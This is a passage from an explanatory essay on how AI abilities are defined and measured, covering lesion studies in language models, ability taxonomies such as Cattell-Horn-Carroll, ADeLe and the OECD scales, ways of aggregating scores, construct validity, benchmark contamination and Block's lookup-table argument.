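Researchers can look for such divisions directly in a network by switching off parts of it and testing what it can still do. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that they searched 18 language models for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, the comparison neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. Switching off these units badly harmed the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. They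 found units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people in some models but not in others. So a separation between inference and other abilities in one model may not hold in another.

Researchers have also partly separated inference from recall. Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2025) removed parts of a model's weights that seemed to mainly store particular pieces of text. The model then lost most of its ability to recite passages from its training data but kept most of its performance on logical reasoning. Its arithmetic got worse, perhaps because it had memorised many sums. This is a single dissociation, so recitation may simply be more fragile than reasoning.

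Zou and colleagues came closer to a double dissociation when they found one group of components for reporting a planted concept and another for locating it. Both tasks are forms of monitoring, so the result doesn't show that monitoring can be separated from another ability. An ability that seems to be missing may only be suppressed. For example, Gemma detected far more planted concepts after Macar and colleagues removed its refusals.

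Unlike neurologists, AI researchers can test the same model before and after damaging it, undo the damage, and damage thousands of random groups of components to see how often chance produces an equally uneven result, which would answer Juola and Plunkett's objection. But in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one layer of a language model, later layers often made up for part of the loss. So components may contribute to inference in the intact model even if switching them off doesn't affect inference.

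A researcher could use the train reports to try to separate contradiction detection from inference. After disabling a group of components, the researcher would ask the model when the train should arrive and, in a separate conversation, whether the report makes sense. A model that still answered "10:30" but no longer objected to 11:00 would have kept the inference and lost the detection. The reverse would be harder to interpret, because a model that couldn't give the right time might still object to 11:00 by inferring, more roughly, that two hours is too long for a 90-minute journey.

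## How lists of abilities are built

A researcher who disables parts of a model will look for a separate contradiction detector only if contradiction detection is on their list of abilities. Lists vary a good deal, partly because their builders start from different evidence: judgments about what counts as thinking, people's scores on mental tests, psychology experiments, the demands of particular tasks, or expert opinion.

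### Analysing the concept of thinking

The list of representation, monitoring, contradiction detection and inference comes from asking what a system must do to count as thinking. A philosopher describes a possible system, judges whether it thinks, and looks for what explains the judgment. A photocopier can produce "9:00" but has no inner state that could be wrong about the time, which is a reason to include representation. A lookup table can give a right answer without working it out, which is a reason to include inference. People who become blind and deaf still think, so sight and hearing are not on this list, though several longer lists include them.

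This method depends entirely on judgments about cases, and careful people judge differently. Sloman used a similar method to arrive at thirteen conditions, including the use of symbols to form goals and make plans. It is hard to see what experiment could show that thirteen is too many or four too few. The method's advantage is that there is a reason for including each ability. Someone who builds a list from test scores has better data but may find it hard to say what the scores have in common.

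### Factor analysis of human test scores

Psychologists who study intelligence have usually built their lists of abilities from test scores. They give many tests to many people, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to explain the correlations between tests by a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors.

Suppose several thousand people take two puzzle tests and two tests of general knowledge. Scores on the two puzzle tests correlate at 0.64, as do scores on the two knowledge tests, but each puzzle test correlates with each knowledge test at only 0.32. If a single factor explained all four tests, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects the factor. It would follow that

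r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄,

where tests 1 and 2 are the puzzles and tests 3 and 4 cover knowledge, because each side would equal the product of all four loadings. But the left side is 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41, and the right side is 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. Two factors fit the figures exactly if each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.5. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Since the two factors are correlated, a statistician can analyse them in the same way and find a more general factor behind both.

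The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has the layers that this procedure produces. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction are at the bottom. The theory combines the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who separated reasoning from acquired knowledge, with that of John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores in a 1993 book. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues explain in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

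Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities and weighted them equally. For each ability, they described tasks that anyone can give a system but did not fix the questions, so that assessors can use the best tests available at the time. Some tasks are very easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The table shows two OpenAI models' scores out of 10 for each ability.

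| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did best on the abilities that depend most on knowledge and text, and scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes learning and retaining new associations, the gist of stories and exact wording from recent experience. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so GPT-5's overall score of 57% no longer indicates how well the best systems perform.

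Factor analysis supports the choice of abilities better than it supports the total score, because the correlations between people's scores don't justify counting each ability as a tenth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory counts three times as much as reasoning.

Factor analysis can also find only abilities that somebody has tested and that vary between people. Nearly every adult can see that "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" conflict, so scores on a test of this would hardly vary. A machine could lack this ability, but an assessor using a list built from human differences would have no reason to check for it.

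### Combining findings from cognitive science

Researchers also divide up the mind using experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on all of these to list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and suppressing habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. An appendix divides the faculties into smaller abilities. Metacognition, for instance, includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors, and judging where a piece of information came from.

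A list built this way can include abilities that intelligence tests neglect, but its builders have to decide which lines of research to trust and where one faculty ends and another begins. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory a tenth of the total in their scheme, while Burnell and colleagues put it among the executive functions because they think it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They also claim that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers could test this claim, but Burnell and colleagues accept that the evidence linking each faculty to such tasks still has to be collected.

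Their protocol for assessing a system has three stages. First, the system does a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. Ideally the questions are private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent body checks both the questions and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. Third, the researchers calculate a percentile for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

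Percentiles put very different tests on one scale, but they depend on how much people's scores vary. Suppose a test contains 100 contradictions and 95% of people find at least 97 of them. A system that finds 96 would be no higher than the 5th percentile, although it missed only four. On a harder test of the same length, where most people find fewer than half, a system could miss 40 and still outperform most of them. The percentile shows how a system compares with people, but an assessor who wants to know how often the system will overlook a contradiction needs the raw score.

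Ten percentiles are also hard to turn into a comparison with whole people. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system outperforms at reasoning may not be the same people it outperforms at memory. If the faculties varied independently, a system exactly at the median on each would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all ten. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would outperform one person in eleven (1/(n + 1) for n faculties).

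The three systems that Burnell and colleagues use to illustrate their profiles are all invented. They consider existing tests inadequate, partly because many good ones are public and partly because there are large gaps in areas such as metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, held a contest for new tests to help fill such gaps. The winners included zxsimon, who has suggested making models bet on their answers to measure their confidence. New test designs help with the first stage of the protocol, but the percentiles also require results from a large sample of people.

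### Rating what tasks demand

An assessor can rate how much of each ability a test question demands without first comparing the people or machines that answer it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They call the result ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

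To choose what to rate, they adapted a list of 14 capabilities that other researchers had based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept those that apply to language models, split some into parts, and added areas of knowledge. Their list therefore also draws heavily on cognitive science. But they could check it in a way that the builders of the other lists have not, because if the scales miss what makes questions hard, the ratings will not predict which questions a model gets right.

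Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

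GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every question on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the levels five people had agreed on.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they left out every question that made a higher demand on some other scale. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates at each level. A curve of this kind has the form

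P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the level of demand, k determines how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the ability. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of success.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they had repeated the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level, and therefore its estimated ability, would have stayed the same. Unlike a percentile or a factor score, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

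In the resulting profiles, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering were clearly better at logic and at reasoning about quantities, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is the least certain, because only about 300 questions tested this ability.

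To test whether the ratings predict success, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each language model, whose only inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored its predictions in the same way as discrimination in monitoring, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, was 0.84 on unseen questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks kept out of the training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks kept out of it. A Llama model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and far lower on new benchmarks.

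Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature*, describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure may be a discrimination score. In the 2025 paper, the discrimination scores for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. Accuracy is also a less demanding measure. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be 71% accurate without distinguishing between questions.

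GPT-4o, which had rated the questions, was also the most predictable of the 15 models. This could mean that it gave higher demand ratings to questions it tended to get wrong. But Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable, so any such effect was probably small.

Most of the correlations between the scales were low or moderate. Only two exceeded 0.8, and both involved the scale for forming concepts, learning and abstraction, which correlated strongly with logical reasoning and with the metacognition scales. Zhou and colleagues argue that even when two scales correlate at 0.8, some questions can demand a lot of one ability and none of the other, and they want future versions to include more of these. The correlations are between the demands of questions, so they can't show whether the abilities vary independently in models. They do mean that an assessor who draws questions at random from existing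 benchmarks will often test abstraction, logic and metacognition together.

The method relies on raters to recognise what a question demands. They can only record demands that have a scale, and a model may solve a question in a different way than they expected. For example, a question about a late train may seem to demand arithmetic, but a model that has already seen the answer can give it from memory. The scale for unusual questions is meant to allow for this, but raters can only guess what a model has seen.

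### Asking a panel of experts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, wanted a measure of AI that policymakers could understand. Its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed nine scales, which 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD released the scales in June 2025 as a trial version.

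According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the panel gave AI the following levels in November 2024:

| Scale | Level |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Manipulation (handling objects) | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

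Experts can rate abilities that have few formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction, and can weigh different kinds of evidence, such as test results, competitions and studies of single systems. But separate groups of experts may apply different standards. On the knowledge scale, language models stop inventing facts only at level 5, while on the metacognition scale, a system can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may have to make the scales consistent.

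The levels are also hard to compare. The builders put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones, so it isn't surprising that every rating was 2 or 3. A 3 for both vision and creativity doesn't mean AI was equally close to human ability in both. And the nine ratings don't describe any one machine. The 3 for creativity reflects systems such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and found surprising strategies, while the panel considered language models typical of level 2. An employer deciding whether to use a particular chatbot would therefore learn little from the ratings alone.

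Expert panels also work slowly. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the scales up to date as one of the project's two priorities for that year. The project then used the scales in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares the abilities of AI with the requirements of occupations and finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presents this measure but no new ratings.

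The ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5 and later models. The panel thought then that language models were too unreliable for level 3 in problem solving because they invented facts. Two years later, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. One success doesn't establish the consistent performance that the OECD requires for a level, but an assessor should treat the level 2 rating for problem solving as a historical record.

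### Where the four abilities appear

Only inference and monitoring have clear places on most of these lists. In the table, "none" means that an ability has no entry of its own, and the words in brackets give the closest entry.

| List | Representation | Monitoring | Contradiction detection | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | none (parts of several abilities) | none (avoiding hallucinations, under memory retrieval) | none (spotting anomalies in images and videos) | deduction and induction, under on-the-spot reasoning |
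| Burnell and colleagues | none (forming concepts, under learning) | monitoring, under metacognition | none (conflict resolution, under executive functions) | reasoning |
| Zhou and colleagues | none (concepts, learning and abstraction) | calibrating knowns and unknowns, under metacognition | none (logical reasoning) | logical reasoning |
| OECD | none (knowledge, learning and memory) | metacognition and critical thinking | none (metacognition and critical thinking) | none (problem solving, and partly language) |

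Representation is missing from these lists because they describe what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out how a system does it so that their list will suit machines of any design. Whether a system has a representation depends on its inner states, which an assessor has to examine, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, or infer from performance on several tasks.

The entries closest to contradiction detection cover only part of it. Burnell and colleagues define conflict resolution as managing conflicting information, goals or responses in order to choose an action. A database does this without detecting a contradiction when it overwrites an old address with a new one. A system could also detect that two witnesses disagree when it has no action to choose. An assessor who wants a separate score for contradiction detection therefore has to collect suitable questions from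 several parts of these lists or write new ones.

### Turning a profile into one number

Readers of a profile often want a single number, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 scored 57% overall despite scoring zero for memory storage, and a system could reach 90% while lacking one ability completely.

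The geometric mean is less forgiving. With scores from 0 to 1, it is

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10).

For GPT-5, the product in the brackets is

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.

Its geometric mean is therefore zero, and no improvement in the other nine abilities could change that.

The better mean depends on how tasks use the abilities. If there are ten kinds of task and each needs a different ability, the arithmetic mean gives the overall share of tasks that the system can do. If a long project needs all ten abilities one after another, the chances of success multiply, so a zero for any one ability means certain failure. For example, a system might have to work out when a train should arrive and then notice that this clashes with the timetable. Most work is somewhere in between. A chatbot can translate a letter without remembering it the next week, but it might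 need that memory if someone employs it for a year.

The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39%, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 57.1%. The geometric mean also depends heavily on how abilities are divided. Suppose the builders had treated memory storage and memory retrieval as one ability and averaged the two scores, giving 20%. Over the resulting nine abilities, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise only slightly, from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%.

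Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He argues that a generally intelligent system needs to be competent in every essential area, because a weakness in one, such as memory, limits what the system can do with the others. His measure uses the generalised mean

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more heavily. Fourati's score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

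½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp.

GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. He used an earlier set of results, in which GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58%.

A score of zero reduces the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 and not 0. The choice of replacement strongly affects the result. The scores in the table of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give a geometric mean of 15% with a replacement of one in a million, 39% with one in a hundred, and 4% with one in a trillion. His averaged score is less sensitive, but it still rises from about 23% with one in a million to about 36% with one in a hundred. A memory test with only a few dozen questions could hardly distinguish a true score of one in a million from one in a hundred.

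As outside evidence, Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of difficult reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, and there is no reason it should match a percentage of human ability. Fourati's objection to the arithmetic mean is more persuasive than the number he puts in its place.

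The same choice arises within each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and none for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Fourati calculates that a geometric mean with the same weights would reduce the 70% to 19%. The weights also determine how much an assessor can learn about particular abilities from the total. The entries closest to inference and monitoring are deduction, worth 2 points out of 100, induction, worth 4, and avoiding hallucinations, also worth 4. Together they make up only a tenth of the total, although a system that could not infer would presumably also lose many points in mathematics.

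An assessor can use the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues to work out which abilities matter for a given task. In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level (2.25) is higher than the task's average demand (1.25), but the system will probably fail because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. The same system would probably succeed at a task that demands 0, 1, 3 and 1, although the average demand is the same.

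## Whether a test measures the ability it names

Comparing a system's ability levels with a task's demands is useful only if the tests behind those levels measured the right abilities. A test labelled "reasoning" might mostly measure a model's knowledge from its training text, or how well it formats answers as instructed. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning or anxiety, that can't be observed directly, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct it names.

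An employer can check a typing test by watching applicants type at work. A reasoning test can't be checked this way because there is no agreed, independent measure of how well anyone reasons. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to check such tests instead.

### Three accounts of validity

The oldest of the three main accounts relies on a network of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a "nomological network". They held that to make clear scientifically what something is, a researcher has to state the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws link constructs to each other, and others link constructs to observable things.

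In their invented example, students who score high on a test also tend to sweat more when told they have failed an exam, with a correlation of 0.50. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense fellow students consider them and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Of the two explanations, only anxiety would account for the whole pattern.

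Under the network account, researchers testing machine reasoning should state beforehand what else a good reasoner should and need not be good at, and then check. They can start with a rough idea of reasoning and improve it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, but now trust thermometers more than touch.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. A law firm that wants to use a reasoning score to choose a model for checking contracts has to argue that the marking was correct, that the model would do as well on new questions of the same kind, that such questions require the reasoning that contracts need, and that the benefits justify the risk of mistakes. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a score may be good enough for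 one use but not for another.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. For a machine reasoning test to meet it, researchers would have to find something in the machine that amounts to an ability to reason and show that it produces the scores.

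### Which account suits machines

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network account is best for language models. He thinks Borsboom's account requires more than anyone can show. Researchers have traced how models do narrow tasks such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but they have not found a mechanism for reasoning in general. Messick and Kane's account avoids this problem but gives little guidance on what reasoning is, and Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

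Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which implies that reasoning scores should rise with working memory. Researchers would write a benchmark for each of the narrower tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. They would give the tests to many models, combine the results into a reasoning score for each model, and check whether the correlations match the theory's predictions.

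If test scores don't relate to each other as the network of expected relations between abilities predicts, either the tests or the network could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. But GPT-5 did fairly well at on-the-spot reasoning while scoring zero for memory storage. That profile would be extraordinary in a person but is unsurprising in a model that starts each conversation afresh, so here it seems more sensible to change the network.

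Borsboom and colleagues objected to validating tests by their correlations, arguing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if a real ability does cause the scores, the expected correlations should be among its effects, so checking for them is at least a necessary test. That is true, but in language models the correlations could also come from model size. Kearns found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for size, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. A "reasoning" test that measured only recall would therefore still correlate with a test of working memory, and this correlation would seem to confirm that the test measured reasoning.

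This is the strongest reply to Freiesleben, and it suggests combining the accounts. Researchers can use the network to work out what a reasoning score should predict. To rule out size as the explanation, they can compare models of similar size, or alter something inside one model and see which scores change.

### Tests that share a label and tests that share a format

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed comparing the correlations between tests to separate the effect of an ability from the effect of the testing method. Suppose many models take two tests of inference and two of contradiction detection. For each ability, one test is multiple choice and the other requires written answers. If the two inference tests correlate at only 0.4, while the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.7, the scores depend more on the format than on the ability.

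Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 for aspects of safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped them by what their creators meant to measure. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

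Models that ranked high on one reasoning benchmark tended to rank high on the others, as expected if the benchmarks measure the same ability. But their rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with their rankings on knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also predicted individual answers, once with a single ability score for each model and once with a separate score for each of two benchmarks. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two reasoning benchmarks the improvement was 0.016, so labeling one benchmark "reasoning" and the other "knowledge" made no useful difference to the predictions.

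Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. The effect of format was especially large for benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

Some benchmarks may have the wrong name. BBQ's creators meant it to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks.

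The study by Desai and colleagues shows that a high score on a typical reasoning benchmark is poor evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular. Its correlations don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are a single ability in machines, because the study did not control for some models being better at everything, and two abilities can vary together while having separate mechanisms.

### Why no task isolates one ability

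Even the simplest test of inference also requires the system to read or see the question, understand the instructions and produce an answer that the assessor can mark. Psychologists call this task impurity. Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy aptitude test, the Relative Movement Test, which turned out to involve two abilities, visualising space and reasoning mathematically.

GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, also tests a mixture of abilities. Its creators say the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require accurate arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting models answer with an expression such as "3 × 14 + 6", which the scoring program then works out. This removes most of the arithmetic but not the reading. The paper recommends testing side skills like reading separately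 and adjusting for them.

An assessor can sometimes estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the ability it names. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, whose scores correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, roughly 36% or more of the variation reflects creativity, so the true share is between about 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the laboratory task may also partly measure something other than creativity, and for language models the effect of size makes this likely.

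Answer formats add distortions of their own. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can solve a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest will score

s = k + (1 − k)/4.

A model that scores 55% on a test with four options per question may be able to solve only 40% of the questions and be guessing the rest. If it can also rule out two wrong options on every question it can't solve, it would score 70% on average. Written answers avoid this problem but are harder to mark. Strict layouts can make scores too low, because a model may work out the right answer and lose the mark for putting it in the wrong place. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured formats that can be difficult for models in themselves.

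### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has met the test questions, or something close to them, during training. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model remembers all of their answers, a model that would otherwise get a share a right will score

c + (1 − c)a.

With a fifth of the questions leaked, a true 60% becomes 68%. The distortion also differs between models, so it can change their order.

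Bean and colleagues point out that benchmark questions can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith, since popular questions spread across the web. A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. If developers repeatedly choose the training methods that raise its score, their models will gradually improve more on the benchmark than in the ability it is meant to measure. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, probably because contamination had raised the original scores.

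However, training on similar questions isn't always a fault. Cronbach and Meehl repeat a distinction the psychologist Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test reflects a real improvement, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of the pupil's ability. An assessor can apply the same rule to a model trained on thousands of logic puzzles by giving it contracts or timetables to reason about.

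To limit contamination, benchmark builders can keep some questions private or generate new ones for each test. They can also put a unique run of characters, called a "canary string", in their files. Developers can use the string to filter the files out of their training data, and an assessor can check whether a model recognises it. These measures don't correct errors in the answer key, which Kearns lists as another common source of misleading scores.

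### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers deal with such problems. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of those papers.

| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
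| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Treated it as a combination of parts | 61.2% |
| Reused material from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Marked at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Experts disagree about nearly half of the definitions, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Convenience also shaped the choice of questions. One example the reviewers give is a maths exam taken without calculators, for which examiners choose easy numbers. A model's score on such an exam would not predict its performance with harder numbers.

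The lack of statistics makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Comparing the models question by question might show whether they really differ, but few builders report enough detail to do so.

The percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024.

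### A machine that looks up every answer

A system can pass a flawed test for an ability it lacks. The extreme case is the lookup-table machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints its next line. After the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

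Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity, since it would have handled any other questions just as well. Yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. So a capacity for sensible responses is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is not evidence that he is good at chess.

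An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour has room for 100 sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a machine that is merely conceivable can refute it. In the same way, a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if it gave the right answer for every animal.

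This reply works against a definition of intelligence, but an assessor tests real machines. No real machine has room for such a table, so one that answers a wide range of unforeseen questions must be using a method that needs less storage. A supporter of behavioural tests could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly without a search that grows unmanageably large. Block answers that this supporter has conceded his point, because the new definition adds a condition about what happens inside the machine.

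Some tests have so few possible questions that a machine could pass them by looking up stored answers. A table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has only a million entries, which any phone could store. A machine could therefore get every one of those sums right without being able to add, but succeeding with random 50-digit numbers would require some ability to add. Block also suggests that a table too small to cover every possible exchange, combined with conversational tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person in a short conversation.

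*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the lack of intelligence of Block's machine in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, behaviour could be enough to tell a thinking machine from an unthinking one. The assessor would still need to know which behaviour to look for, and hour-long conversations like those Block describes would not reveal it.

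### Failures that come from the test

Block thought a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose brains process information quite differently, and said it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out intelligence in a lookup table, but doesn't require any particular kind of processing instead.

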